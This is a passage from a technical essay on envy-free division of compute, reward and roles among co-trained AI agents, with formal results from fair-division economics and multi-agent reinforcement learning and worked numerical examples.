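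Rotation also assumes that agents don't mind when their turn comes. An agent may prefer to go first if early progress speeds up later training, and reversing the order every round reduces that advantage but doesn't remove it. For machines, rotation seems to have the lowest overhead of the four remedies, as long as turns are long compared with the handover. It cannot help with an evaluation slot that is available only once, such as a single session with human testers before a deadline.

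## Splitting reward

"Reward" can mean a training signal, a team payoff or something an agent can spend. A training signal is the number that a learning algorithm is designed to increase. The developer's code can produce any amount of it, so giving one agent more doesn't leave less for the others. A team payoff, such as the money a team earns for a finished job, is limited, so whatever one member receives is unavailable to the rest. Spendable rewards, such as compute credits, are as scarce as the hardware they buy, and a developer can split them by the same rules as the hardware.

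A formula can make a training signal look scarce, as in J-Zero, but a different formula could give both the Challenger and the Solver full reward. Envy is possible even without scarcity. If a developer designs a separate reward scheme for each agent, one agent might do better by its own objective under another agent's scheme.

### Personal bonuses and penalties

*Envy-free Policy Teaching to Multiple Agents* (Gan, Majumdar and colleagues, 2022) has the closest formal result. In its setting, a teacher wants every agent to follow the same policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each state of the environment. The agents have different preferences, so the teacher adds bonuses or penalties to each agent's own reward. Suppose one agent dislikes the desired action and needs a bonus of 1 to choose it, while another would choose it anyway. The plan that changes the rewards least gives a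 bonus only to the first agent, and the second then envies it.

In the model, agent $i$ earns $R_i(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and the teacher adds $\delta_i(s,a)$. A reward that arrives $t$ steps later counts for $\gamma_i^t$ as much, where the discount factor $\gamma_i$ is below 1 and is higher for more patient agents. If agent $i$ follows policy $\pi$ under the adjustments $\delta$, its total is

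$$\rho_i^{\pi}(\delta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma_i^t\,\bigl(R_i(s_t,a_t)+\delta(s_t,a_t)\bigr)\right].$$

The teaching works if the target policy $\pi^*$ beats every other action in every state by at least a small margin $\varepsilon$. Here an agent's bundle is its set of adjustments, and Gan and colleagues define three versions of envy-freeness:

| Version | Condition for all agents $i$ and $j$ | Meaning |
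|---|---|---|
| Weak | $\rho_i^{\pi^*}(\delta_i) \ge \rho_i^{\pi^*}(\delta_j)$ | no agent would gain from another's adjustments while following the target policy |
| Standard | $\rho_i^{\pi^*}(\delta_i) \ge \max_{\pi}\rho_i^{\pi}(\delta_j)$ | no agent would gain from another's adjustments even if it could also change its policy |
| Strong | $\delta_i = \delta_j$ | every agent has the same adjustments |

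The standard version most closely matches envy-freeness for compute, since an agent that received another's GPUs could also use them in its own way. Under this version, an agent choosing from a common menu of schemes would pick its own scheme.

If penalties are allowed, even the strong version is always possible. Suppose every agent's own reward per step lies between $-h$ and $h$, and let $T$ be the largest value of $1/(1-\gamma_i)$ in the group. The teacher subtracts $2hT+\varepsilon$ from an agent's reward whenever the agent takes a non-target action. An agent that follows the target policy gets at least $-hT$ in total. An agent that deviates incurs the penalty immediately and gets at most $hT$ from everything else, so it ends up at least $\varepsilon$ worse off. With $h=1$ and a highest discount factor of 0.9, a penalty just over 20 is enough. Every agent faces the same penalty, and none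 incurs it while following the target policy.

### When only bonuses are allowed

Without penalties, even the weak version can be impossible. Gan and colleagues prove this with two agents that have the same rewards but discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5. There are two rooms, X and Y, and each agent is equally likely to start in either. Moving from one room to the other earns 1. The teacher wants an agent in X to stay there forever and an agent in Y to end the episode by stopping, but neither earns anything.

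Let $x_i$ be agent $i$'s bonus for each step it stays in X, and $y_i$ its single bonus for stopping in Y. Agent 1 is more patient and values a permanent stream of $x$ per step at $10x$, while agent 2 values it at $2x$. If the teacher ignores envy, it needs only to give each agent just over 1 per step for staying, plus a stopping bonus of just over 10 for agent 1 and just over 2 for agent 2. Agent 2 then envies agent 1's stopping bonus. Raising agent 2's stopping bonus to 10 would tempt it to leave X unless its bonus for staying also rose above 3, and agent 1 would then envy that larger bonus for staying.

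The proof shows that no other choice of bonuses escapes the problem. To keep agent 1 from leaving Y and agent 2 from leaving X, the teacher needs

$$y_1 > 9x_1 + 1, \qquad y_2 < 4x_2 - 2.$$

Weak envy-freeness requires

$$10x_1 + y_1 \ge 10x_2 + y_2, \qquad 2x_2 + y_2 \ge 2x_1 + y_1.$$

Adding the last two inequalities gives $x_1 \ge x_2$, and the second of them then gives $y_2 \ge y_1$. Putting everything together,

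$$9x_1 + 1 < y_1 \le y_2 < 4x_2 - 2 \le 4x_1 - 2,$$

which is possible only if $x_1$ is negative, and that would be a penalty. The patient agent needs a stopping bonus that is large compared with its bonus for staying, and the impatient agent needs the reverse. But the patient agent cares more about the bonus for staying, so avoiding envy pushes the bonuses the other way.

The conflict disappears if the agents are equally patient. With a discount factor of 0.9 for both, each could receive 2 per step for staying and 20 for stopping. Gan and colleagues prove more generally that a common discount factor makes the strong version possible with bonuses alone. The teacher pays every agent the same large bonus for each target action. If an action ends the episode, the teacher pays the value of all the remaining bonuses at once. Equally patient agents agree on that value. The developer usually sets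 the discount factor for AI agents, so this condition is easier to meet than with human students.

### The cost of avoiding envy

The fair scheme with the smallest adjustments can be computed quickly by solving an optimization problem. The problem's variables are the adjustments and the value of each state to each agent, under its own adjustments and under every other agent's. The equations that link these values are linear, and so are the conditions for teaching and for all three versions of envy-freeness. For the standard version, the problem needs only an upper limit on what an agent could earn with another's adjustments, because an agent whose own total is at least that high has no envy. Gan and colleagues measure the size of the adjustments as the square root of the sum of their squares, which makes the problem convex.

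They also compare the lowest cost with and without fairness. If there are $n$ agents and $m$ combinations of a state and an action, the worst-case ratio grows in proportion to these quantities:

| Allowed adjustments | Weak | Standard or strong |
|---|---|---|
| Bonuses and penalties | $T\sqrt{m}$ | $nT\sqrt{m}$ |
| Bonuses only, common discount factor | $nT\sqrt{m}$ | $nT^2\sqrt{m}$ |

The number of agents matters because a bonus that only one agent needs may force the teacher to change the rewards of all the others. In the paper's worst case, copying that bonus to the other agents would draw them away from the target policy, so the teacher has to adjust the rewards for many more actions to bring them back.

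These ratios count every number in the reward scheme, including penalties that no agent ever incurs. If they counted only the reward actually handed out, the total for the scheme with identical penalties would be zero once the agents followed the target policy. Gan and colleagues suggest total payments as an alternative measure, which would turn the problem into a linear program. They expected similar bounds for this measure but found that the bounds might also depend on where the agents start.

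The theory leaves out much of what happens in co-training. It assumes each agent learns in a separate environment, so it doesn't cover a Challenger whose reward depends on a Solver's grades. The teacher must know every agent's own reward function and must already have a complete target policy, which a developer could perhaps teach more directly by imitation. The theory also assumes the agents have finished learning, whereas an agent that is still exploring would receive some of the penalties.

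The comparison also covers only the added reward. Under the weak version, what agent $i$ earns from the target policy by its own reward function appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels. An agent that earns very low reward from the policy can therefore have no envy and still be much worse off than the rest.

### What fairness methods in multi-agent learning optimise

Most work on fairness in multi-agent reinforcement learning does not test for envy. It combines the agents' total rewards into one number and trains for that. Ju, Ghosh and Shroff (2023), in *Achieving Fairness in Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes Using Reinforcement Learning*, study a family of such objectives called α-fairness. If $V_i$ is agent $i$'s expected total reward, the objective is

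$$\sum_i \frac{V_i^{1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha},$$

with $\sum_i \log V_i$ in its place when $\alpha=1$. At $\alpha=0$ this is the plain total. At $\alpha=1$ it is equivalent to maximising the product of the agents' values. As $\alpha$ grows without limit, it approaches the max-min rule, which makes the lowest value as high as possible.

Except at $\alpha=1$, these objectives depend on the scale of each agent's reward. Suppose two agents share one machine and each earns 1 per hour on it. For any positive $\alpha$, the best split gives each of them half the time. Now multiply agent 2's reward by $k$. The ratio of agent 2's time to agent 1's becomes $k^{(1-\alpha)/\alpha}$, so with $k=4$ the shares are:

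| $\alpha$ | Agent 2's share of the machine | Who envies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (total) | 100% | agent 1 |
| 0.5 | 80% | agent 1 |
| 1 (product) | 50% | nobody |
| 1.5 | 39% | agent 2 |
| very large (max-min) | 20% | agent 2 |

The rescaling doesn't change how each agent compares the two shares, so an equal split would still be envy-free. But the max-min rule cuts agent 2's share from 50% to 20%, because larger numbers make agent 2 look better off. Ju and colleagues describe the same effect with two jobs on one machine, where max-min fairness gives the job with the higher reward less access.

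Fair objectives are also harder to optimise than total reward. Standard planning methods add up rewards backwards from the last step, which fails when the objective is not a sum. Ju and colleagues instead optimise the frequency of each action in each state. Every agent's expected reward is linear in those frequencies, so finding the fairest policy becomes a convex problem. A central controller chooses the policy. The method requires rewards above zero because some of the objectives fall without limit as a reward approaches zero.

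### Experiments with fair objectives

An early method for separate learners is the Fair-Efficient Network, or FEN, by Jiang and Lu (2019), in *Learning Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems*. If $u_i$ is agent $i$'s average reward so far and $\bar u$ is the average across agents, FEN trains agent $i$ on

$$\hat r_i = \frac{\bar u/c}{\epsilon + |u_i/\bar u - 1|},$$

where $c$ is the highest reward possible in one step and $\epsilon$ is 0.1. The numerator rewards the group's success, and the denominator penalises an agent for being either above or below the average. An agent that is 50% above average gets one sixth of the signal it would get at the average. To make this easier to learn, each agent has a controller that switches between a policy trained on the ordinary reward and three others trained to behave differently from one another.

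Jiang and Lu tested FEN on small simulated games. In one, four agents compete for a single machine on a grid. In another, ten Pac-Man characters eat ghosts, and each ghost eaten makes the eater bigger and faster, so early winners tend to keep winning.

| What each agent maximises | Machine in use | Share of time, worst-off and best-off agent | Ghosts eaten | Ghosts, worst-off and best-off agent |
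|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own reward | 96% | 0 and 0.88 | 791 | 1 and 202 |
| The lowest agent's reward | 47% | 0.07 and 0.16 | 18 | 0 and 7 |
| The average reward | 84% | 0.05 and 0.46 | 527 | 2 and 126 |
| FEN's reward | 90% | 0.18 and 0.28 | 830 | 79 and 94 |

FEN lost a little machine time in the first game but raised the total by about 5% in the second. Agents trained to raise the lowest reward did badly even on that measure, probably because one agent's actions rarely change the group's minimum, so each agent has little to learn from.

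FEN aims for equal value, so whether it removes envy depends on the setting. With a single machine, equal value means equal time, so no agent envies another, although the trained agents still fell short of that at 0.18 and 0.28. In the third game, five agents collect gems of three types, and each needs its own combination to make a part. If all five made the same number of parts without wasting gems, no agent could make more parts with another's gems, but only because of the combinations Jiang and Lu chose. If one agent needed twice as many gems of each type as another, equal output would cause envy, just as it does when one agent has a harder task.

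Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026) train agents directly on the α-fair objective in *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithms, α-fair HAPPO and α-fair HATRPO, estimate how much each action helps or hurts every agent, then divide each agent's estimate by its expected total reward raised to the power $\alpha$. At $\alpha=1$, an agent with an expected total reward of 10 counts about a tenth as much as one with an expected total reward of 1. The agents update one at a time in random order, each accounting for the updates before it. For the exact version of the method, Xu and colleagues prove that the objective never falls and that the policies approach a point where no agent can raise the objective by changing only its own policy.

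They tested $\alpha$ values of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 in two games about shared resources. In Harvest, apples grow back only if the agents leave enough of them. In CleanUp, apples grow only if some agents spend time cleaning a river. Higher values of $\alpha$ generally made the rewards more equal. The fair algorithms also gathered slightly more apples in Harvest than the versions that maximise the total, but the gain in CleanUp was minimal. An older, simpler method with the $\alpha=1$ objective did about as well as α-fair HATRPO in Harvest and apparently better than both new algorithms in CleanUp. Above $\alpha=1$, training became unstable because it depended too heavily on the agents that were learning worst.

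There is therefore some support for $\alpha=1$ in both theory and practice, although Xu and colleagues add a small constant to every reward, which makes even this choice slightly sensitive to scale. Setting $\alpha=1$ does not guarantee freedom from envy in these games, because the earlier result about maximising the product assumed that agents use their shares separately. In CleanUp, one agent's apples depend on another's cleaning.

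These methods also replace the objectives that a test for envy would use. Xu and colleagues train all their agents to maximise the same fair objective, so by that standard no agent would envy another. A developer could still test for envy with the original rewards, but both papers instead measure how equal the rewards are.

### Equal division or credit by contribution

A team payoff is a single divisible good if every member simply wants more of it, so only equal division is envy-free. The main alternative is to pay members for what they contribute. Lloyd Shapley proposed a standard way to do this in 1953. Let $v(S)$ be what a group $S$ could earn without the others. Imagine the members joining one at a time, credit each with the amount by which its arrival raises the payoff, and average over every possible order:

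$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

Suppose a coding agent earns 6 alone, a testing agent earns nothing alone, and together they earn 10. If the coder joins first, it adds 6 and the tester adds 4. If the tester joins first, it adds nothing and the coder adds 10. Averaging over the two orders gives Shapley values of 8 for the coder and 2 for the tester, so the tester envies the coder. Equal division gives each of them 5, which removes the envy but leaves the coder with less than the 6 it could earn alone. Here a developer has to choose between avoiding envy and making the team worth joining for every member.

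If the payoff is only a training signal, this choice is unnecessary, because the developer can copy the number and give both agents the full 10. Information about who helped is still scarce. Jiang and Lu's agents that maximised the average reward had this kind of shared signal. In the game with gems, where a product needs one part from each agent, these agents finished only 9 products, compared with 19 for selfish agents and 48 for FEN. One of them made 71 parts, most of which were wasted.

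Shapley values are more informative, but computing them exactly requires a payoff for every group of agents. Ten agents form 1,024 groups, counting the empty one, and each may need several evaluation runs. A developer could reasonably train the agents on estimates of their contributions and still divide any spendable payoff equally, because the two kinds of reward need not match.

### When agents are not equally productive

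Comparing payoffs alone ignores the work behind them. An agent that earns more may also have given up more time it could have spent on its own training. If each agent's bundle includes both its payoff and its free time, an envy-free and Pareto efficient division may not exist. Pazner and Schmeidler proved this in 1974 for people who divide their time between work and leisure. Thomson explains that the result holds even when preferences and production are linear, as long as people differ in productivity.

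An example with AI agents shows why. Two agents each have their own machine for one hour, which they can spend on a job or on their own training. An hour on the job earns 4 credits if agent 1 does it and 1 credit if agent 2 does it. Agent 1 values an hour of its own training at 3 credits, and agent 2 values one at 2. It is efficient for agent 1 to work, since 4 is more than 3, and for agent 2 to train, since 1 is less than 2. (It can also be efficient for agent 2 to work if it receives no credits, but then it envies agent 1.)

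Let $c_1$ and $c_2$ be the credits they receive, with $c_1 + c_2 = 4$. To avoid envy, the split must satisfy

$$c_1 \ge c_2 + 3 \quad\text{and}\quad c_2 + 2 \ge c_1.$$

Agent 1 must therefore receive at least 3 credits more than agent 2, but no more than 2 credits more, which is impossible. With 3.25 credits for agent 1 and 0.75 for agent 2, each envies the other. Trading places would not help, because agent 2 would earn only 1 credit in agent 1's job.

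Economists have proposed several ways to choose a split in such cases. In each row of the table, agent 1 works and agent 2 trains.

| Rule | Agent 1's credits | Agent 2's credits | Who envies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent keeps what it earns | 4 | 0 | agent 2 |
| Each is as well off as with a free hour and half a credit | 3.5 | 0.5 | agent 2 |
| Equal budgets for buying credits and time | 2.5 | 1.5 | agent 1 |
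| Equal credits | 2 | 2 | agent 1 |

The first row satisfies a weaker test that Varian proposed in 1974. An agent's envy counts only if the agent would still want the other's reward when it had to do enough work to produce the same output. Agent 2 would need four hours to earn 4 credits, so its envy does not count. Thomson notes that this test lets talented people keep all the benefits of their talent, which is easier to defend if they earned their skills than if they were born with them. That defence seems weak for co-trained agents, whose skills may just reflect how much compute the developer gave them earlier.

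Equal budgets have the opposite problem, because they can make an agent worse off for being more productive. Suppose the developer prices each agent's hour at what it would earn, so agent 1's hour costs 4 credits and agent 2's costs 1, and gives each agent a budget of 2.5. Agent 2 buys back its own hour and has 1.5 credits left. Agent 1 cannot afford its own hour, so it works throughout and ends up with 2.5 credits, less than the 3 it would have valued an hour of training at.

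The developer could avoid envy by letting both agents train for the whole hour, since their bundles would then be identical. But compared with the second row, both would lose the equivalent of half a credit.

Differences in productivity do not always cause this conflict. A solution exists if less productive people need more compensation for giving up their time, a condition Thomson attributes to Thomas Piketty. In the example, if agent 2 valued its training at 3.5 credits instead of 2, any gap of 3 to 3.5 credits between the agents would work. *Equity in Production Economies with Dedicated Factors* (Kranich, 2017) proves, under standard assumptions, that a solution also exists if the agents' time has no use except production. Both agents would then work and could take 2.5 credits each. But Kranich argues that envy-freeness is not a suitable idea of fairness in that setting. In the example,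 it would not take into account that agent 1 earned 4 of the 5 credits.

Another solution works for AI agents but not for people. A developer can move machine time between agents and run several copies of one model, whereas a person cannot give an hour of leisure to someone else. In the example, two copies of agent 1 could use both machines for the job and earn 8 credits. Giving each agent 4 credits is efficient and envy-free, and it leaves both better off than in the second row. The remaining obstacle is any fixed cost of running an extra copy, such as loading time. Thomson reports a 1992 result by Rajiv Vohra that a fixed cost can rule out an efficient and envy-free division even when everyone is equally productive.

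## When one agent's share changes another agent's results

The theorems so far assume that an agent cares only about its own bundle. Even in Gan and colleagues' theory of reward, each agent has a separate environment. But agents trained together often compete or cooperate, so compute given to one can help or harm another. Economists call these effects externalities, and they change which splits are envy-free.

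### Opponents, testers and partners

*Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trains one language model to write programs and another to write tests for them. The coder earns more reward when its programs pass, and the tester earns more when they fail, so a better tester tends to lower the coder's reward. But the coder also needs a capable tester, because a weak one writes trivial tests that let flawed programs earn reward. A tester that is too strong writes tests so hard that the coder learns nothing from them.

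Two agents can each affect the other's results. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) train a Conjecturer to set mathematical problems and a Solver to prove them. The Conjecturer earns nothing for a problem that the Solver never solves, or for one among the easiest 30% of its batch. One training algorithm made the Solver's answers almost deterministic, so it solved most problems either every time or never, and the Conjecturer had almost no reward to learn from. When the team froze the Conjecturer, the Solver soon ran out of useful new problems and proved fewer theorems than when both models trained.

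An opponent's compute can help or hurt an agent, depending on how the developer measures success. In *Search Self-play* (2025), the solver's training reward quickly rose to about 0.9 against a fixed proposer of tasks. The reward dipped when the proposer also trained, because the tasks became harder, but training both produced the best average score. A fixed proposer would therefore be better for the solver if success means training reward, but worse if it means final ability.

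Agents that work together also affect each other's results. *Avalon-M1* (2026) trains every agent on the same team reward, so compute that improves one agent benefits them all. Individual rewards can instead hurt the team. *Compositional RL* (2026) found that training a model on its own correct answers can improve the model but make it a worse collaborator. Training on the joint result raised average scores by 4.0 to 5.4 points under three methods of collaboration.

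### Envy by swapping

If agent 1 takes agent 2's bundle, agent 2 has to hold something else, and with externalities agent 1 cares what that is. The usual solution is to compare whole outcomes. Let $V_i(A)$ be agent $i$'s payoff from the whole split $A$, and let $A^{i\leftrightarrow j}$ be the split after agents $i$ and $j$ exchange bundles and everyone else keeps theirs. A split is envy-free if

$$V_i(A) \ge V_i(A^{i\leftrightarrow j}) \quad \text{for all agents } i \text{ and } j.$$

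Without externalities, this is the same as the earlier definition. Velez (2016) points out in *Fairness and externalities* that Foley's original test already involved people imagining that they had changed places. He prefers it to a rival test by Kolm, which compares everyone having agent $i$'s bundle with everyone having agent $j$'s. Kolm's test can require comparing impossible outcomes, such as three agents all holding the only fast machine.

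The condition becomes simpler if payoffs add up item by item. Let $V_i(j,x)$ be agent $i$'s payoff from agent $j$ holding item $x$. Connor, Narayan and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Asymptotic Bounds for Fair Division With Externalities*, show that agent $i$'s envy of agent $j$ depends only on

$$v_{i,j}(x) = V_i(i,x) - V_i(j,x),$$

which is what agent $i$ gains by holding the item itself instead of leaving it with agent $j$. Agent $i$ envies agent $j$ if $v_{i,j}(A_j) > v_{i,j}(A_i)$. This looks like the ordinary test for envy, but an agent can now have a different valuation for each agent it compares itself with.

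### Rivalry in the running example

Suppose there are two agents, and each one's payoff is its own training speed minus $k$ times the other's. *Truthful Cake Cutting Mechanisms with Externalities*, by Li, Zhang and Zhang, uses a similar model in which an agent gains or loses a percentage of the value that others report for their pieces.

Agent 1 has the slow GPU and a fraction $a$ of the fast one, and agent 2 has the rest. Their speeds are $1+2a$ and $5(1-a)$. After a swap, agent 1 would train at $2(1-a)$ and agent 2 at $1+5a$, so agent 1 has no envy if

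$$1+2a-5k(1-a) \;\ge\; 2(1-a)-k(1+5a).$$

Rearranging this, and doing the same for agent 2, gives

$$\frac{1+4k}{4+10k} \;\le\; a \;\le\; \frac{4+k}{10+4k} \qquad (0 \le k \le 1).$$

Connor and colleagues' formula helps explain these limits. If agent 1 takes the fast GPU from agent 2, agent 1 gains 2 in speed and agent 2 loses 5, so the fast GPU is worth $2+5k$ to agent 1. The slow GPU is worth $1+k$. The ratio of these values, $(2+5k)/(1+k)$, is an effective speedup, which plays the same role as the ordinary speedup did before.

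| $k$ | Agent 1's effective speedup | Agent 2's effective speedup | Envy-free values of $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (partners) | −1 | 8 | 0 to 0.438 |
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 0.25 to 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 4 | 0.333 to 0.375 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 5/14 (about 0.357) only |

Rivalry brings the agents' effective speedups closer together and narrows the range, while partnership widens it. At $k=-0.5$, agent 1 prefers that agent 2 keep the fast GPU, so it is content with the slow GPU alone.

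The equal-budget market gives agent 1 a quarter of the fast GPU, and agent 1 envies agent 2 whenever $k$ is positive. Agent 1 would train at 1.5 with either bundle, but a swap would cut agent 2's speed from 3.75 to 2.25, so agent 1 would gain $1.5k$. The market would avoid envy if the agents bid according to their effective speedups. At $k=0.5$, for example, agent 1 would then get a third of the fast GPU. But with three agents, one agent may have a different effective speedup for each rival, and therefore no single valuation to bid with.

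At $k=1$ the game is zero-sum, so one agent loses whatever the other gains from a swap. A split is then envy-free only if both agents are indifferent to swapping. J-Zero is close to this case, although Chu and colleagues describe its Challenger and Solver as "adversarial but not strictly zero-sum", since the Challenger must also keep its tasks valid and diverse. The split at 5/14, which Gandiva_fair's pricing rule produces for these two agents, is envy-free for every $k$ from 0 to 1.

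The identical split remains envy-free however strong the rivalry, because swapping identical bundles changes neither agent's results. Rivalry also reduces how much the agents lose by keeping that split. At $k=0.5$, moving from the identical split to 5/14 raises their payoffs from 0 and 2.25 to about 0.11 and 2.36. At $k=1$, the move raises neither payoff, though the developer's total training speed would still rise from 4.5 to 4.93.

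If $k$ is above 1, each agent cares more about slowing its rival than about its own training. Apart from giving both agents identical shares, every envy-free split of the whole pool then gives agent 1 more than half of the fast GPU, even though agent 2 makes better use of it. At $k=2$, for example, agent 1 could have 65% of the fast GPU while agent 2 has the other 35% and all of the slow GPU. Total speed would be only 4.05.

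### Existence when compute is divisible

Envy-free splits still exist for finely divisible resources under mild conditions. *Externalities in Cake Cutting* (Brânzei, Procaccia and Zhang, 2013) gives each agent a separate valuation for what every agent receives. It uses a theorem that a cake can always be divided into $n$ bundles that are equal under all these valuations. Swapping two such bundles changes no payoff, as with the identical split. The method needs at most $(n-1)n^2$ cuts, or 900 for ten agents. If every cut meant a 45-second handover, these would take more than 11 hours.

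These bundles also satisfy a stronger condition called swap stability, which means that no agent would gain if any two agents, including two others, swapped bundles. Brânzei and colleagues prove that a swap-stable split of the whole cake is always proportional, meaning that each agent gets at least $1/n$ of its best possible payoff. With three agents, envy-freeness alone no longer guarantees this. Suppose a tester benefits only if coder A works in the evening or coder B works in the morning, but A wants and has the morning, and B wants and has the evening. The tester gets nothing, and only a swap between the coders would help it, not a swap of its own hours with either coder's.

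Even with two agents, it can also be impossible to find an envy-free split of a cake if the protocol can ask only a finite number of separate questions about what an agent gains from its own piece and from the other's. In Brânzei and colleagues' proof, both agents must be exactly indifferent to swapping, as at $k=1$. Cut-and-choose would still work if the protocol could ask agent 1 about the whole outcome. Agent 1 would say where to cut so that it would not mind a swap, and agent 2 would then choose.

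### Machines with and without payments

Velez studies agents that each receive one object and some money, which could stand for a machine and some credits. He proves that an envy-free split exists if externalities are anonymous and there is enough money to compensate all but one of the agents for missing any particular object. Externalities are anonymous when an agent's payoff stays the same if the others exchange bundles among themselves. In this setting, envy-free splits are also the outcomes of an equal-budget market if each agent considers what its choice leaves for the others.

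When agents care about who holds what, no amount of money may be enough to prevent envy. In Velez's counterexample, restated here with machines, agent 3 cares only about credits. Agent 2 values the fast machine at 1 credit more than either of the other two. Agent 1 competes with agent 2 and loses the equivalent of 2 credits when agent 2 has the fast machine.

1. Agent 3 must have at least as many credits as anyone else. Agent 1 must have as many as agent 3, since it could swap with agent 3 without affecting agent 2.
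2. Agent 2 must have the fast machine, or it would envy the agent that does.
3. Agent 2 can have at most 1 credit less than agent 1, or it would prefer agent 1's bundle.
4. Agent 1 then envies agent 2, because a swap would cost it at most 1 credit and save it 2.

Money is more useful when the externality comes from the money itself. Suppose each credit that one agent receives is worth some fraction of a credit to every other agent, perhaps because it pays for software they can all use. Velez proves that an envy-free split among $n$ agents exists if all these fractions are below $1/(n-1)$, which is a quarter for five agents, and the budget is large enough. Every such split is also Pareto efficient.

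Aziz, Suksompong and colleagues prove in *Fairness Concepts for Indivisible Items with Externalities* (2021) that, without payments, two agents can always reach EFX but three sometimes cannot, even if payoffs are additive. Three agents with additive payoffs can always reach it when there are no externalities. The counterexample is equivalent to dividing six ordinary machines and one special one. Each ordinary machine is worth 5 to the agent that holds it. The special machine is worth 1 to agent 1 and 8 to agent 2 or agent 3, but agents 2 and 3 each lose 16 if the other gets it.

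- **Agent 1 has the special machine.** If it has at most one ordinary machine, its bundle is worth at most 6. Another agent has at least three ordinary machines, still worth 10 to agent 1 after it removes one. If agent 1 instead has two or more ordinary machines, then agent 2 or agent 3 has at most two, worth 10. That agent values agent 1's bundle at 13 or more, even with one ordinary machine removed.
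- **Agent 2 has the special machine and at least one ordinary one.** Taking the special machine from its rival would be worth 24 to agent 3. Agent 3 therefore needs five ordinary machines, which leaves none for agent 1.
- **Agent 2 has only the special machine.** Agents 1 and 3 must then have three ordinary machines each. Compared with agent 1, agent 2 values its own machine at 8 and agent 1's bundle at 10 after one removal.

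The last two cases are the same if agent 3 has the special machine, so no EFX split exists.

EF1 is easier to reach. Aziz and colleagues prove that it is always possible for two agents, and for three if all payoffs are 0 or 1 and no agent would rather another had an item. *The Complexity of Fair Division of Indivisible Items with Externalities* (2023) conjectured that it is possible for any number of agents with such payoffs. Connor and colleagues disproved this. They showed that removing on the order of $\sqrt n$ items is always enough to end any agent's envy of another, and that some cases require that many. However, their lower bound is

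$$\frac{1}{96}\sqrt{\frac{n-3}{2}},$$

which is above 1 only when there are more than 18,000 agents. EF1 may therefore still be achievable for most groups that a developer would train together, but nobody has determined the smallest group for which it can fail.

### Unequal roles

Some agents exist only to make another agent better. For AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, Google DeepMind (2019) added exploiters, agents whose sole purpose was to expose the main agents' weaknesses. AlphaStar's twelve agents each trained on 32 chips, so swapping shares would have changed nothing. In *TStarBot-X* (2020), a smaller system for the same game, the main agent trained on 32 GPUs and each exploiter on 8.

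A test for envy should swap the agents' compute but not their roles. Each agent's objective comes with its role, so swapping roles too would make it unclear which agent's objective to use when evaluating the result. With roles fixed, a TStarBot-X exploiter would probably envy the main agent, because after the swap the exploiter would have 32 GPUs to the main agent's 8 and could win more games.

Equal strength does not remove this envy. Suppose finding a weakness takes a quarter as much compute as fixing it, so that an exploiter with $e$ GPUs beats a main agent with $m$ GPUs with probability

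$$\frac{4e}{4e+m}.$$

When the exploiter has 8 GPUs and the main agent has 32, the exploiter wins half its games. If they swapped shares, it would win 94%, so it envies the main agent. If both had 20 GPUs, neither would envy the other, but the exploiter would win 80% of the games. A developer who mainly wants a strong main agent may reasonably accept the exploiter's envy.

A different objective can remove the envy without moving any compute. One option is to replace the exploiter with a Challenger like SCOPE's, whose reward peaks when the Solver succeeds half the time. With 8 GPUs for the Challenger and 32 for the Solver, the Solver succeeds exactly half the time. Swapping their shares would cut the Solver's success rate to 6%, leaving both agents worse off, so this unequal split is envy-free. This assumes that extra compute makes the Challenger's tasks harder, but in practice the Challenger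 might use it to judge their difficulty better. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) describes how, without such a peak, a challenger could make a whole codebase unreadable, and the solver would stop learning because it could no longer find the fault.

In TStarBot-X, exploiters with shorter training periods could hardly catch up with the main agent, and the gap widened as training went on. TStarBot-X started some exploiters from models that specialised in one strategy, and others could continue from an earlier exploiter that won 20% to 50% of its games against the main agent. This made the games closer, but an exploiter could still have gained from more GPUs.

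When agents have different roles, it can also be unclear what counts as an equal share. In Code-A1, the coder writes 8 programs per question, and the tester writes 8 sets of tests for each program, or 64 in total. Only 8 of the 64 go into the tester's update, so the two models train on equal numbers of samples. Wang and colleagues chose this arrangement to balance training compute, but the tester still generates eight times as many responses as the coder.

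### When the other agents improve

A split that is envy-free at the start of training may not stay that way. *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (2026) writes a challenger's reward for task $x$ as $r_c(x,\theta_t)$, where $\theta_t$ is the solver's parameters in round $t$. As the solver learns, the same task earns the challenger a different reward. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) describes the same link between a proposer of programming problems and its solver.

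In the running example, suppose agent 2 starts setting harder tests, and agent 1 has to write longer programs to pass them. If these raise agent 1's speedup from 2 to 3, then even at $k=0$ agent 1 needs at least a third of the fast GPU to avoid envy, instead of a quarter. A split that gave it 30% would now cause envy, although neither agent's hardware had changed.

A developer could update the split as new estimates of the valuations come in, or judge envy over the whole run. The second option requires knowing what would have happened if two agents had swapped shares from the start. Testing one agent against saved copies of the others would not show this, because the others would have developed differently too. According to *Large Language Models over Networks* (2026), an agent trained against a fixed partner also learns to act independently instead of adapting to its partner's changing strategies.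 Ten agents form 45 pairs, so testing every swap from the start could take 45 more training runs. Short trial swaps partway through training would take less compute but would miss slower effects.

The identical split needs no such tests, as long as the agents receive their shares at the same time. If they take turns on a machine, the first agent's progress may already have changed what the machine is worth to the second.

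## What could count as an AI agent's utility

Apart from the identical split, whether any split so far is envy-free depends on what the agents value. In the GPU examples, each agent valued the training it could get done, which a developer can measure. But training is only a means to an agent's objective, and that objective could be at least three things: the reward function the developer wrote, the preferences that best explain the agent's behaviour, or the preferences the agent states when asked. A split can be envy-free under one of these and not under another.

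### The reward function the developer wrote

The developer can easily observe the written reward, because it is the developer's own code or grading model, but outsiders usually cannot see it. Even the developer needs a trial run or a forecast to know how much reward an agent would earn with another agent's bundle.

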